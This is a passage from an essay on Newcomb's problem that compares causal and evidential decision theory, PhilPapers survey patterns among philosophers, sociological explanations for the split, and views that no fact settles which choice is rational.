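The two-boxer compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000, and $1,000 with nothing. Each comparison includes a case in which the predictor is wrong, and the player is nearly certain that she is not in such a case. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, 99 players in 100 leave with exactly $1,000,000 or exactly $1,000. Horgan held that she should compare those two outcomes, because they are the ones she can seriously expect.

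A two-boxer can agree that she will almost certainly end up with one of the two sums, but add that the predictor has already settled which, and that her confidence in its record gives her no power over the prediction. Backtracking also needs some limit. In the smoking gene case, a person could reason that if she refused a cigarette, she would have to lack the gene. Few one-boxers want to accept that as a reason to refuse, so they need to explain why the predictor is different. The tickle defence is one attempt to explain this.

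Horgan himself came to think that neither side could win, and in a 1985 paper he called the debate a stalemate. Once the two readings are distinguished, the parties must argue about which should guide action, and their reasons convince only people who have already taken a side. One-boxers say that their reading concentrates on what will probably happen, and two-boxers say that theirs concentrates on what is still open. Both are right about their own readings, but they still disagree about which of these things to consider when choosing, and that is close to the original question.

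That verdict goes beyond Lewis's remark that the two camps rely on different kinds of conditional. Lewis still thought his side was right, whereas Horgan, who had defended the other side in print, concluded that he had no neutral argument for it.

### Price's agent-based account of causation

Huw Price claims that taking one box causes the forecast. His argument rests on a general account of causation and begins with the purpose of causal beliefs. *The philosopher's paradox*, a paper on how to decide coherently in Newcomb's problem, lists him among the defenders of one-boxing for work published in 1986, 1991 and 2012.

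1. A person who is deliberating wants to know which outcomes become more likely on the supposition that she freely does a certain act.
2. To call the act a cause of an outcome is to say that, from her standpoint, it makes the outcome more likely in this way.
3. Most misleading correlations fail this test. Someone who decides to push the barometer's needle down learns nothing about the weather, so the needle doesn't cause storms.
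4. The predictor's record covers people who deliberated freely and chose as they pleased. The correlation between choice and forecast therefore survives when the player takes up the standpoint of someone deciding.
5. So taking one box counts as a cause of the million's being there.

Price worked out the general account with Peter Menzies in 1993. On their view, one event causes another if bringing about the first would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about the second. They compared causation to color, which we also understand through our own responses to things. Critics replied that "bringing about" is already a causal notion, so the definition is circular. Menzies and Price answered that people know from their own experience of acting what it is to bring something about, before they have any theory of causes.

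The account makes causation run backward in time, which sounds absurd. Price replies that the basic laws of physics look almost the same in both directions of time, so the direction of causation must come from something else. He argues that it comes from the situation of agents, who can usually find out about the past before they act but not about the future.

Michael Dummett, another of the one-boxers that *The philosopher's paradox* lists, had described a tribe whose young men travel for two days to hunt lions, hunt for two days, and take two days to come home. Their chief dances for all six days to make them brave, including the last two, when the hunt is over. Dummett argued that the chief's belief that the last two days of dancing help is harder to refute than it looks, provided he has no independent way of learning how the hunt went before he decides whether to dance. Newcomb's player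 is in a similar position, since she can't look into the opaque box.

So whether her choice affects the box depends on what she knows. If both boxes are transparent and she sees the million, taking one box no longer gives her evidence about the forecast, so by Price's standard it no longer causes the money to be there. A friend standing behind the box would also deny that the choice makes a difference. Price accepts that causation is relative to a perspective. Someone who thinks causation exists independently of anyone's perspective will see this as a reason to reject the theory.

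Price also used Lewis's own method to argue against him. Lewis explained objective chance through its role in guiding belief: a person's confidence in an outcome should equal its known chance, unless she has evidence that bypasses the chances, such as a report from a reliable crystal ball. Suppose a fair coin will pay $1,000,000 on heads, and the player may take $1,000 before the toss. A source with foreknowledge tells her that the coin lands heads for 99% of those who decline the $1,000 and for 1% of those who take it. Lewis's account of chance seems to let her expect heads if she declines. Under his decision theory, she should take the $1,000, because doing so has no effect on the coin. Price thinks these two parts of Lewis's philosophy conflict, and that Lewis should have treated causation as he treated chance, as something we understand through its role in rational deliberation.

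### Ahmed's denial that causation matters

Arif Ahmed defends one-boxing without revising the usual view of causation. He grants the two-boxer's claim that the choice has no effect on the contents of the box, but denies that this is a reason to take both boxes. He thinks the player should judge each option by how good an outcome it indicates. Elga quotes Ahmed's claim that one-boxing will enrich us "as surely as water will wet us".

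Ahmed's argument depends on cases where causal reasoning looks foolish even to people drawn to two-boxing. One such case, from his 2014 book, involves no predictor. A player who is certain that determinism is true must accept one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

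P concerns the past, which she can't affect, and Bet 1 leaves her $9 better off than Bet 2 whether P is true or false. Causal decision theory therefore recommends Bet 1. But anyone who takes Bet 1 was caused to take it, so P is false and she loses $1. Anyone who takes Bet 2 wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should take Bet 2, and that her inability to change the past is no reason to take Bet 1.

The case has the same structure as Horgan's complaint, with certainty in place of a 99% record. Causal theory gives weight to a combination, Bet 1 with P true, that the player knows will not occur. A causal theorist could amend the theory to ignore combinations the player is certain can't happen. She would then take Bet 2, but she would also have to take one box if she knew the predictor was infallible and both if it erred once in a million. Few theorists would welcome such an abrupt change between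 certainty and near certainty. She could instead take Bet 1 and say that the loss was unavoidable given the past. That reply is consistent, but many people will find it harder to give here than in Newcomb's problem, because no one has been rewarded or punished for being predictable.

### Which disagreement divides specialists

Two questions are in play: whether the player's choice influences the forecast, and whether influence is what ought to guide her.

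| | Does the choice influence the forecast? | Should influence guide the choice? | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis, Gibbard and Harper, Joyce | No | Yes | Two boxes |
| Price | Yes, from the player's standpoint | Yes | One box |
| Horgan in 1981 | Not in the ordinary sense | No, what backtracking conditionals imply should | One box |
| Ahmed | No | No, evidence should | One box |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | No, but both depend on one procedure | No, that wider dependence should | One box |

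When Wolfgang Spohn came to defend one-boxing, he also kept the causal rule but changed his account of the problem's causal structure. Two-boxers disagree about the second question too. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, reject the usual causal form of dominance, which they think has counterexamples. They still recommend taking both boxes, because they think rational choice should be guided by what would actually be most valuable.

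The diagnosis fits Price best, since he and Lewis give different answers to the first question. But they may still agree about what the world is like. Without using the word "cause", both can accept that the contents of the box stay the same while the player thinks, and that a player who can't look inside should expect the million if she decides on one box. They would then disagree mainly about which of these facts she should act on. Price builds the answer into his definition of causation, so he can't cite the definition as an independent reason for taking one box. Lewis is not much better off, because he chose his similarity standards to fit the causal judgments he started with.

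Two people can also agree on a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, and disagree only about whether a deliberating person should erase one of the arrows. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the player's earlier brain state to both the forecast and her choice. If she treats her choice as an intervention, something that comes from outside the graph, she erases the arrow leading into it. The choice is then no evidence about the forecast, and two-boxing follows. If she leaves the arrow in place, the choice remains evidence. Spencer notes that an essay by Reuben Stern in the 2018 collection deals with how such graphs should represent agency.

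Ahmed and Lewis accept the same causal story but give opposite advice, which is the clearest evidence against making causation the root of the split. People can therefore disagree about which boxes to take without disagreeing about causation, though a disagreement about causation may still be enough to divide them in some cases.

### What the surveys show

If philosophers' answers to Newcomb's problem came from their general views about causes and freedom, the two should correlate in surveys. The 2009 PhilPapers survey asked about free will and laws of nature, but not about causation. To compare two questions, the organizers scored each answer from 2 for accepting a view to −2 for accepting its rival, with 0 for undecided, as PhilPapers' *Correlations* explains. They left out anyone who had skipped a question or did not know the issue. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rise together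 perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

PhilPapers' *Highest linear correlations* goes down to 0.1, and no pair on it connects Newcomb's problem with free will or with laws of nature. The links that do appear are weak:

| Answer on Newcomb's problem | Goes with | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One box | Identifying with Wittgenstein | 0.150 |
| One box | The A-theory of time | 0.141 |
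| One box | Non-physicalism about the mind | 0.139 |
| One box | Non-classical logic | 0.136 |
| Two boxes | Atheism | 0.125 |
| Two boxes | Scientific realism | 0.121 |
| Two boxes | Identifying with Lewis | 0.119 |

A correlation of 0.141 means one answer accounts for about 2% of the variation in the other. By comparison, the belief that free will exists and is incompatible with determinism correlates with non-physicalism at 0.386.

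The link with time runs the wrong way for the diagnosis. A-theorists hold that the present is objectively special and that time really passes. One might expect them to be firmest about the past being over and done with, and so to favor two boxes. They lean very slightly toward one. A likelier explanation is that one-boxing is somewhat more common among philosophers whose other views are less typical of specialists in decision theory. In 2009 those specialists were more physicalist, more atheist and more inclined to think free will compatible with determinism than philosophy faculty in general, according to *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*

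Of the 892 philosophers who answered the 2020 survey's question about causation, 37% favored the view that causes make a difference to their effects, 23% that causes produce them through a process, and 21% that causation can't be explained in other terms. PhilPapers reports that no answer to this question has a correlation stronger than 0.27 with an answer to any of the main questions, so views of causation would account for at most about 7% of the variation in answers to Newcomb's problem. None of the survey's strongest correlations, those of 0.35 or more, involves Newcomb's problem.

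In one reader's tally of the answers most closely linked to Newcomb's problem in 2020, one-boxers equaled or outnumbered two-boxers in 17 groups, including virtue ethicists (112 to 100) and communitarians in political philosophy (84 to 67). None of the 17 groups was defined by a view of causation, free will or laws of nature.

These results count against the idea that a philosopher's general metaphysics settles the answer, but they are a poor test of the narrower claim about control. Only 37 respondents thought that causation doesn't exist, and they have the clearest reason to reject a causal decision theory. An agent-based account like Price's was not among the options, and no cluster of write-in answers on PhilPapers' list corresponds to it. A typical 2009 comparison included about 650 people, so a true correlation as high as 0.18 could also have fallen below the cutoff by chance.

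The survey questions are about what causation is, and most answers leave open what Newcomb's player controls. Someone who thinks that causes make a difference still has to say whether to hold the past fixed when working out what difference the choice would make. To find out what philosophers think the player controls, the survey would have had to ask whether the player has any influence over the forecast. Experimenters have measured that belief in people outside philosophy, but neither PhilPapers survey asked philosophers about it.

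## The view that training and incentives in the profession sustain the split

Philosophers' training predicts how they answer Newcomb's problem better than their views about causation do, since specialists in decision theory choose two boxes far more often than other philosophers. This suggests a sociological explanation based on who goes into decision theory, what they learn there, and what kind of work gets them published and hired. On this view, universities would go on producing a two-boxing majority and a one-boxing minority even if one side had much better arguments.

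### How the profession could favor causal decision theory

CDT suited philosophers who already worked with counterfactuals. Stalnaker published a theory of conditionals in 1968, and Lewis published a book on counterfactuals in 1973. When Gibbard and Harper published their formula in 1978, readers only had to attach probabilities to statements that many of them already knew how to interpret.

Economists had learned from game theory to rule out dominated strategies, and taking one box is dominated if the predictor counts as a player who has already moved. Statisticians later developed causal models, which distinguish the recovery rate among people who take a drug from the rate that would result if doctors gave people the drug. Randomized trials measure the effect of giving the drug, and CDT values acts in much the same way, by their effects.

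Teaching may have spread the theory further. Lewis taught at Princeton, Gibbard at Michigan and Stalnaker at MIT, and all three departments train many future professors. Career incentives may have kept philosophers committed to it. A philosopher who has worked on CDT for years can turn each new counterexample into a paper that repairs the theory, but abandoning the theory would make much of her earlier work less valuable. Referees who learned the same theory may also find a repair easier to judge than a replacement.

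Incentives could also help sustain one-boxing. Defenders of EDT are unusual, so an editor who wants both sides in a collection has reason to include one. The fewer one-boxers there are, the less competition each faces. A profession with these incentives could keep a stable majority and minority for decades, roughly as the surveys found.

The dates, the formulas and the university posts are on record, but the rest is conjecture. Nobody seems to have traced decision theorists' answers to their teachers, or compared the careers of people who kept a theory with those of people who gave it up. Princeton also doesn't fit the teaching explanation well, because Richard Jeffrey, who founded EDT, was Lewis's colleague there for many years, and students could learn either theory from its founder.

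### From undergraduates to specialists

The clearest sign that training matters comes from the 2009 PhilPapers survey. In *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, the researcher Carl Shulman compared survey answers from undergraduates, faculty and specialists. Shulman would take one box, but thought the pattern among philosophers was a reason to re-examine that choice.

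| 2009 respondents | Number | One box | Two boxes | Other | One-boxers among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy undergraduates | 217 | 18.4% | 16.1% | 65.4% | 53% |
| Philosophy faculty | 931 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 47.4% | 40% |
| Decision theory specialists | 31 | 25.8% | 61.3% | 12.9% | 30% |

In the last column, one-boxing falls steadily from a slight lead among undergraduates to a clear minority among specialists. But the share of all respondents who chose one box rises with training, from 18.4% to 25.8%, while the share who answered "other" falls by far more. If the three groups show what happens to one person over a career, training mostly gives an opinion to people who had none, and about six in seven of the new opinions are for two boxes. It doesn't turn many one-boxers into two-boxers.

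The groups are small, so the differences between them are uncertain. Only 75 undergraduates took a side, and more than half of those only leaned toward their answer. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between undergraduates and faculty about one time in thirty. The gap between faculty and specialists is less certain, because only 27 specialists took a side, and their answers would fit a true one-boxing share anywhere from about 16% to 48%. The 2020 survey gives much stronger evidence of that gap, because it included more specialists and found a larger difference.

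Undergraduates who fill in a survey run by an index of philosophical research are probably not typical students either. More than half, 114 of the 217, said they weren't familiar enough with Newcomb's problem to answer. Those who knew it may have learned about it in a course taught by a two-boxer.

### Answers by field in 2020

If training in particular tools leads people to take two boxes, answers should differ between fields that use those tools and fields that don't. The table gives the 2020 answers for selected fields. It covers the departments chosen to match the 2009 list and leaves out people who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. Respondents could list several fields, so the rows overlap.

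| Field | People | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 22 | 23% | 73% |
| Social and political philosophy | 62 | 19% | 48% |
| General philosophy of science | 53 | 26% | 51% |
| Philosophy of language | 100 | 25% | 47% |
| Philosophy of mind | 96 | 25% | 45% |
| Logic | 58 | 26% | 43% |
| Epistemology | 129 | 32% | 47% |
| Metaphysics | 123 | 32% | 44% |
| Normative ethics | 102 | 32% | 42% |
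| Applied ethics | 50 | 34% | 38% |
| Philosophy of cognitive science | 50 | 32% | 36% |
| Aesthetics | 14 | 29% | 21% |
| Ancient Greek and Roman philosophy | 17 | 41% | 29% |
| All philosophers | 470 | 28% | 43% |

Two-boxers outnumbered one-boxers in 25 of the 27 fields with figures. The exceptions were aesthetics, where one-boxers led by one person, and ancient philosophy, where they led by two. These groups are so small that a single discussion among colleagues could change the result.

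The survey figures give little support to the idea that the semantics of counterfactuals made philosophers two-boxers. Philosophers of language, logicians and metaphysicians are the most likely to know it well. Among those who took a side, 65% of philosophers of language, 62% of logicians and 58% of metaphysicians chose two boxes, compared with 61% of all philosophers. Political philosophers have much less use for the theory, and 72% of those who took a side chose two boxes. Knowing the semantics may matter only to people who also apply it to decisions, but the survey can't test that.

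Familiarity with a formal system doesn't always lead people to favor it. In the same survey, 54% of logic specialists who gave a definite answer favored classical logic, the standard system that students learn first, compared with 73% of other philosophers. Expertise in logic seems to go with more doubt about the standard system, so decision theorists' preference for CDT needs a more specific explanation than habit.

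### Learning, selection and conformity

Specialists could favor two boxes because they learned from studying the arguments that the case for two boxes is stronger, or at least learned to accept the stipulation that the choice doesn't affect the contents. The trend would then be some evidence that two-boxing is right.

Decision theorists could also have been inclined to take two boxes before they entered the field. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, found that the gap between specialists and non-specialists was largest in the philosophy of religion, where 78% of specialists who took a side were theists, compared with 17% of non-specialists. The obvious explanation is that religious people are drawn to the subject. Few students come to decision theory with a firm view about two boxes, but they may come with a way of thinking that favors one answer.

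The specialists' other views suggest something of this kind. In 2020 they were more likely than other philosophers to prefer capitalism to socialism, and to think that a person would survive having their brain replaced by a digital emulation (both correlations are 0.15). The strongest link, at 0.21, is with the Humean view of practical reason, which holds that a person's reasons for acting depend on what she wants. The correlation between specializing in decision theory and taking one box is −0.13. All these figures are low partly because only 48 of the 1,785 respondents listed decision theory. Training in decision theory doesn't cover capitalism or brain emulation, so some of these differences probably existed before the training. But many decision theorists also study economics, which could have shaped their politics.

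Conformity is the third possibility. A student may adopt the answer of people she admires, or learn that defending one-boxing looks naive. The survey was anonymous by default, so respondents didn't have to please their colleagues. But someone who has worked among two-boxers for years may sincerely believe an answer she first adopted to fit in.

She may also be wrong about what her colleagues think. For *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) asked philosophers to guess how the profession would answer their 2009 survey, and the guesses were often far off. They describe an author who plans an article around the belief that most philosophers reject a certain distinction, when a large majority accept it. Pressure to conform could therefore push philosophers toward a view they wrongly believe most of their colleagues hold.

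Researchers could separate the three readings by asking students for their answer before a decision theory course, after it and some years later. Some students would have a one-boxing teacher and others a two-boxing teacher, with the same reading list. If students of both teachers moved toward two boxes, that would support learning. If each class moved toward its own teacher's answer, that would support conformity. If the answers hardly changed, but the students who went on to specialize had chosen two boxes from the start, that would support selection. No study like this seems to exist.

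The available data provide only limited evidence. Among philosophers who answered both surveys, one-boxing went from 23.1% to 21.7% and two-boxing from 35.0% to 33.5%, so the gap between them barely changed after eleven more years in the profession. Any learning or conformity that produces two-boxers must therefore happen early, probably in graduate school. However, these are totals, and individuals may have switched in opposite directions.

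If training and incentives steadily pushed philosophers toward two-boxing, the two-boxing majority should also grow as new professors replace old ones. But in comparable departments, the majority was the same size in 2020 as in 2009. PhilPapers lets readers view graduate students' 2009 answers separately, but these come from different people at a single time, so they can't show whether anyone changed their mind.

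The survey's own records may allow a better test of the teaching explanation, because respondents in 2020 could give the institution and year of their doctorate. If the founders' students had inherited their views, graduates of Princeton, Michigan and MIT should stand out. The published geographic correlations are only by world region, and Newcomb's problem isn't among the strongest of them. It is also missing from the list of answers most closely linked to age, which suggests a correlation weaker than about 0.13. But almost three-quarters of respondents gave a birth year between 1960 and 1989 and would have done their doctorates after CDT appeared, so the survey has few older philosophers to compare them with.

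### LessWrong as a mirror case

In the same post, Shulman raised the possibility that arguments and social pressure on the LessWrong forum pushed members the other way, toward one-boxing. Nine in ten members who picked an answer chose it. Almost everything the forum had published on decision theory argued for one-boxing or took it for granted, and its members had, on average, less training in philosophy than professional philosophers. Shulman thought opinion there might shift toward two-boxing if academic decision theorists came to the forum to argue for it, or if the pressure to favor one box eased.

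Shulman also tested a more flattering explanation, that members were hedging. Because $1,000,000 is so much more than $1,000, a player who gives even a modest probability to a theory that recommends one box might reasonably take one box to be safe. Members who were hedging should have reported only moderate confidence that one-boxing is right. But 77% of those polled put their confidence at 80% or more, and most were almost certain.

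Commenters on the post offer the same three explanations that apply to philosophers. Members might have read better arguments for one-boxing than most philosophers have. The forum might attract people who already favored one box and lose those who didn't. Or members might be copying Yudkowsky, the forum's best-known writer and a committed one-boxer. One commenter had thought two-boxing was obviously correct until reading the forum, while another found one-boxing obvious on first meeting the problem elsewhere.

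A commenter observed that the forum is no different in principle from a university department with a leading defender of some theory. We would expect more believers in the theory there than in the discipline as a whole, and arguments, recruitment and deference can each explain the difference. Another commenter proposed a control group of people who resemble the forum's members but have never read about Newcomb's problem there, but nobody seems to have recruited one.

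Many forum members also think of themselves as Bayesians, people who reason with conditional probabilities, which EDT uses. One commenter remarked that a person who identifies as a Bayesian is already halfway to EDT. Members who write software also find it easy to imagine a predictor that runs a copy of the player. Shulman guessed that graduate students in philosophy would move toward one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code. But he doubted that this would turn a majority of almost three to one for two-boxing into nine to one for one-boxing.

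People in this community sometimes use the sociological explanation against academic philosophy alone. One contributor compared the 2020 results by field, thought decision theorists were badly wrong, and treated a smaller lead for two-boxing as a sign of a healthier field. The contributor admitted that the explanations came after the fact and that some groups were tiny. But the ranking is circular as a criticism of philosophers, because it measures a field's health by how much it agrees with the critic. Others have suggested that specialists don't want the argument to end because they make a living from it. But decision theorists have plenty of other subjects, such as risk and infinite values, and few of their jobs depend on this problem.

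A two-boxer can explain one-boxing on the forum as deference to Yudkowsky as easily as a one-boxer can explain two-boxing among specialists as deference to Lewis. The forum shows more of the usual signs of conformity, since it has less dissent and its members read mostly one side, while academic journals and collections publish both. One-boxers can answer that a group may also be nearly unanimous because its members are right, but they then need to explain why the forum's readers would see the right answer more easily than people who study the problem for a living.

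Yudkowsky, in the comments, offered a kinder account of philosophers. He said they had a convincing technical theory that recommended two boxes, and nobody had yet worked out the more technical theory that would explain why one box is right. He thought a good enough account of that theory might convert much of the field, which would show that philosophers had no other important motive for two-boxing. His paper with Soares on functional decision theory appeared in 2017, and the 2020 survey found no such conversion. Three years may be too short, and many specialists may not have read the paper, but so far the result doesn't support the idea that philosophers two-boxed only because they lacked a better theory.

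### A majority and a minority

The profession can't have created the disagreement. Nozick's friends and students split almost evenly in the 1960s, before anyone had published causal decision theory, and newspaper readers with no training are still divided. At most, training has shifted an existing split toward two-boxing.

Explaining why people hold a view doesn't show that the view is false. A child may know that seven times eight is fifty-six only because a strict teacher made her recite it, but the answer is still fifty-six. The sociological explanation gives reason to doubt two-boxing only if the process that produced two-boxers would have produced them whether or not they were right, as conformity would but learning would not.

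Social influences can, however, change how much weight a head count deserves. If most of the 48 specialists learned the problem from the same few papers and teachers, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 48 people who worked it out separately. The same is true of the 726 one-boxers in the forum's survey, probably to a greater degree.

This explanation is weakest at accounting for the one-boxing minority. Incentives that favor CDT should reduce the number of one-boxers over time, but roughly a quarter of the specialists who take a side are still one-boxers. They can also get their work published. Spencer notes that the view in Greene's contribution to the 2018 collection, when applied to dispositions, recommends taking one box even when both are transparent, which most philosophers find much harder to accept than ordinary one-boxing. This is evidence that editors tolerate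 dissent, though not that they reward it.

Showing that incentives sustain the one-boxing minority would require evidence that one-boxing papers get published more easily than expected from the number of one-boxers, or that one-boxers cluster around a few teachers. Ahmed and Price both taught at Cambridge, which fits the idea of a cluster, but they could easily have reached the same answer independently.

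## The view that there is no fact about which choice is rational

Some philosophers think neither answer to Newcomb's problem is correct, and that the debate has lasted because there is no correct answer to discover. If so, training and incentives would have the most influence on experts' views, since nothing else could settle the question.

The claim that there is no fact about which choice is rational is stronger than Horgan's verdict of stalemate. In a stalemate, neither side can persuade the other, but one of them may still be right. If there is no fact of the matter, even a perfect reasoner could not find the right answer. The claim also differs from the diagnosis that the dispute is verbal. Two people can pass Chalmers's test because they understand the question in the same way, and the question may still have no answer.

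### Anti-realism about rationality

Anti-realists about rationality deny that any choice is rational or irrational as a matter of fact, in Newcomb's problem or anywhere else. Allan Gibbard, who published the causal formula with William Harper, later became one of the best-known defenders of this kind of view. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he defended an expressivist theory, which holds that a person who calls an act rational is expressing her acceptance of norms that permit it, not describing the act.

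Applied to the boxes, the theory runs like this:

1. A two-boxer who calls two-boxing rational expresses her acceptance of norms that tell people to choose acts for their effects.
2. A one-boxer who calls one-boxing rational expresses his acceptance of norms that tell people to choose the act that is the best news.
3. Accepting a norm is not a belief about some further fact, and the two already agree about the boxes, the money and the predictor.
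4. They therefore disagree as two people do who are planning a trip together and want to go to different places. More information need not bring them together.

An expressivist can still take a side, as Gibbard did. One philosopher who published their answers to the 2020 survey on PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses* accepts expressivism about morality, thinks there is no fact about which normative concept is most fundamental, and accepts two-boxing. Many expressivists would even say "it is true that two-boxing is rational", because they think calling a claim true only endorses it.

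Error theorists go further and think that claims about what people ought to do are meant to describe facts that don't exist, so all of them are false. Few philosophers hold this view even about morality. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 5% accepted or leaned toward error theory and 11% toward expressivism.

General anti-realism explains little about Newcomb's problem. If there are no facts about rational choice, there is no fact about whether the student should study for her exam, yet everybody agrees that she should. An anti-realist still has to explain why people's norms give the same answer about the exam but different answers about the boxes.

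### Indeterminacy

A more limited version of the view explains that difference. Williams (2014) writes in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, "Sometimes, the facts run out." The paper's first example is a patch of color between red and orange. Nothing makes it definitely red, and better eyesight would not help. Someone could make the word "red" precise by drawing a boundary that either includes the patch or excludes it. Philosophers call each way of making a term precise while keeping its clear cases a sharpening. A ripe tomato is definitely red because it is red on every sharpening, but there is no fact about whether the patch is red because it is red on some sharpenings and not on others.

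Adam Bales (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Pluralism*, argues that the term "rationally permissible" is indeterminate. On his view, EDT and CDT each correspond to one way of making it precise, and neither fully describes rational choice.

The word "rational" may have no settled meaning in Newcomb's problem because people learn it from ordinary decisions, such as studying for an exam, where an act that is evidence of a good result also helps to cause it. Evidential and causal decision theory both fit those cases, so nobody had to settle what "rational" means when an act is evidence of a good result but doesn't help to cause it. Similarly, nobody has to decide where red ends until someone asks about a borderline patch.

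If EDT and CDT are the only two sharpenings, the concept gives these results:

| Problem | EDT | CDT | Which act is rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exam | Study | Study | Studying |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor right 99% of the time | One box | Two boxes | No fact |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor right 50% of the time | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two-boxing |
| Transparent boxes, with the million in view | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two-boxing |

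The answer therefore changes with the predictor's accuracy. Two-boxing is definitely permissible up to 50.05% accuracy, and above that there is no fact about which choice is rational. People who follow FDT and leave the $1,000 behind when they can see the million are definitely wrong, unless FDT also counts as a sharpening.

On the usual treatment of vague terms, a statement is true if it holds on every sharpening. With a 99% predictor, exactly one act is rational on each sharpening of "rational". So it is true that exactly one of the two acts is rational, although it is not true of either act that it is the rational one. The claim that there is no fact about which act is rational therefore doesn't mean that both acts are fine.

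### Several standards and no ranking

Other pluralists think there are several standards of rational choice, each gives a definite answer, and nothing ranks one above another. A hiker can ask for the shortest route or the safest one, and both questions have answers. But if the routes differ, there may be no fact about which is simply best. In Lewis's terms, one-boxing would be V-rational and two-boxing U-rational, and "Which is rational?" would be an incomplete question.

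Bales calls his view pluralist, but he treats rationality as a single concept whose boundary is unsettled, and does not take EDT and CDT to be two separate kinds of rationality. On his view, a player can say only that her choice is rational on one way of making the concept precise, whereas on the unranked view she can truly say that it meets a standard of rationality.

A pluralist can still hold that there is a fact about which choice is rational. In *Rational monism and rational pluralism* (2020), Spencer argues that different quantities make an option permissible on different occasions. If so, each occasion can still have a definite answer.

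### Why the usual tests don't settle the question

The best evidence for the view is that nobody has found a test both sides accept. There was such a test for the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another door that he knows has no prize behind it, and the contestant may switch. In 1990, thousands of readers, many with doctorates, wrote to the columnist Marilyn vos Savant to deny that switching helps. They were wrong. Everyone agreed that the better strategy was the one that won more often, and anyone who plays the game many times finds that switching wins two times in three.

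Playing Newcomb's game many times would not settle the dispute, because both sides already agree on what the results would be. The usual tests also assume what one side believes. One test asks who ends up richer, which lets the contents of the opaque box vary with the choice, as one-boxers do. Another asks which choice does better when the contents are held fixed, as two-boxers do. A third asks which theory would have been more profitable to hold before the prediction was made. This assumes that if a theory is better to hold, the acts it recommends are rational, which defenders of causal decision theory deny.

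Each theory is also internally consistent. If both fit all the agreed facts, and every test favors the theory it assumes, one explanation is that there is no further fact about which choice is rational.

Isaacs and Levinstein's *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (2024) supports part of this argument but threatens the rest. Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right that EDT is flawed because it manages the news, but they deny that Newcomb's problem shows this, because other theories, including FDT, also recommend one-boxing and don't share the flaw. So the test that most two-boxers rely on fails, as the no-fact view predicts. But if some other case does show that EDT is mistaken, then EDT is not an acceptable way to make "rational" precise, and one of Bales's two sharpenings is ruled out.

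### Objections

Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no fact, as the letters to vos Savant illustrate. The lack of a shared test is better evidence, but someone may yet devise one. Mathematics offers a stricter standard. Logicians have proved that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics. Even so, only 29% of the philosophers who answered PhilPapers' 2020 question about it thought it has no determinate truth value, while 38% thought it has one. Nobody has a comparable proof about Newcomb's problem, and it isn't clear what the axioms would be.

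The story about ordinary cases also has a gap. Saul Kripke described a rule that matches addition for all the numbers a person has ever added and gives the answer 5 for larger ones. Her past sums fit both rules, but few people conclude that the larger sums have no correct answer. So two rules can fit every familiar case even if there is a fact about the unfamiliar ones. A defender of indeterminacy can reply that Kripke's rule is contrived, while EDT and CDT are both simple and natural. Most specialists would dispute that, since they think only one of the two is natural and the other is a mistake.

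The smoking gene case is harder for Bales's proposal. If EDT recommends not smoking, the proposal implies that there is no fact about whether a person who enjoys cigarettes should give them up because abstaining is evidence that she lacks the gene. Most people think she clearly should not give them up for that reason, and would conclude that EDT gets the case wrong. The tickle defence would avoid this result, but if Eells was right, it also leads EDT to recommend two boxes, which would make two-boxing definitely rational. The proposal therefore works only if the defence succeeds in the smoking case but not in Newcomb's problem.

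Conflicting strong judgments may also be a reason to look for a better theory. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support CDT and that Ahmed's examples support EDT. He proposes a single rule meant to get all the cases right, rather than concluding that the concept of rational choice is unsettled. On his account, an option's value depends on how probable a good outcome is in the possible worlds where the player takes that option and everything her decision doesn't causally affect is as it actually is. If such a rule works, the mixed judgments are evidence about a single standard.

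People on both sides also feel that there is a right answer. Nozick's friends thought the half who disagreed with them were being silly. People don't usually react that way when they disagree about whether a borderline shade is orange. The indeterminacy view can explain part of this, since it allows that exactly one act is rational, but it can't explain why each person feels sure which act it is. That feeling is poor evidence of a fact, though, because equally confident people gave opposite answers.

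### How many philosophers think there is no fact

PhilPapers' summary of its 2020 survey results for Newcomb's problem counts the answer "There is no fact of the matter" under "other", together with undecided respondents and those who found the question unclear. That category came to 30.8% of the 1,071 people who answered, so the share who chose "no fact" was smaller, probably much smaller. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that 4% of philosophers said there was no fact about whether a person would survive having her brain replaced by a digital emulation, and 3% said the same about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about how confident a person should be that a coin landed heads. Similar rates for Newcomb's problem would mean that between 30 and 45 people chose "no fact".

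Apparently none of the 22 decision theorists in the comparable departments said there was no fact about which choice is rational. Five endorsed one box, 16 endorsed two, and two were undecided, which accounts for all 22 because one person endorsed both. Specialists do give the "no fact" answer to other questions, since two of the 12 who answered the question about brain emulation chose it. Among the undergraduates who took the 2009 survey, two of the 90 who knew Newcomb's problem and gave an answer said there was no fact.

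These figures probably undercount anti-realists. An expressivist who would take both boxes can truthfully answer "two boxes", and the survey didn't ask respondents what makes their answer correct. About a quarter of philosophers rejected moral realism in 2020, and some of them presumably think the same about rationality. The figures are stronger evidence against indeterminacy, because someone who accepts Bales's account has little reason to pick a side. His account also doesn't predict that specialists would favor two boxes by three to one, so that majority needs a separate explanation, such as training.

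Bales has continued to defend CDT against particular objections in *Intentions and instability* (2020) and *Bad Apples and Broken Ladders* (2022). This is consistent with his pluralism, since an objection that refuted CDT would leave only one sharpening.

### Choosing without a correct answer

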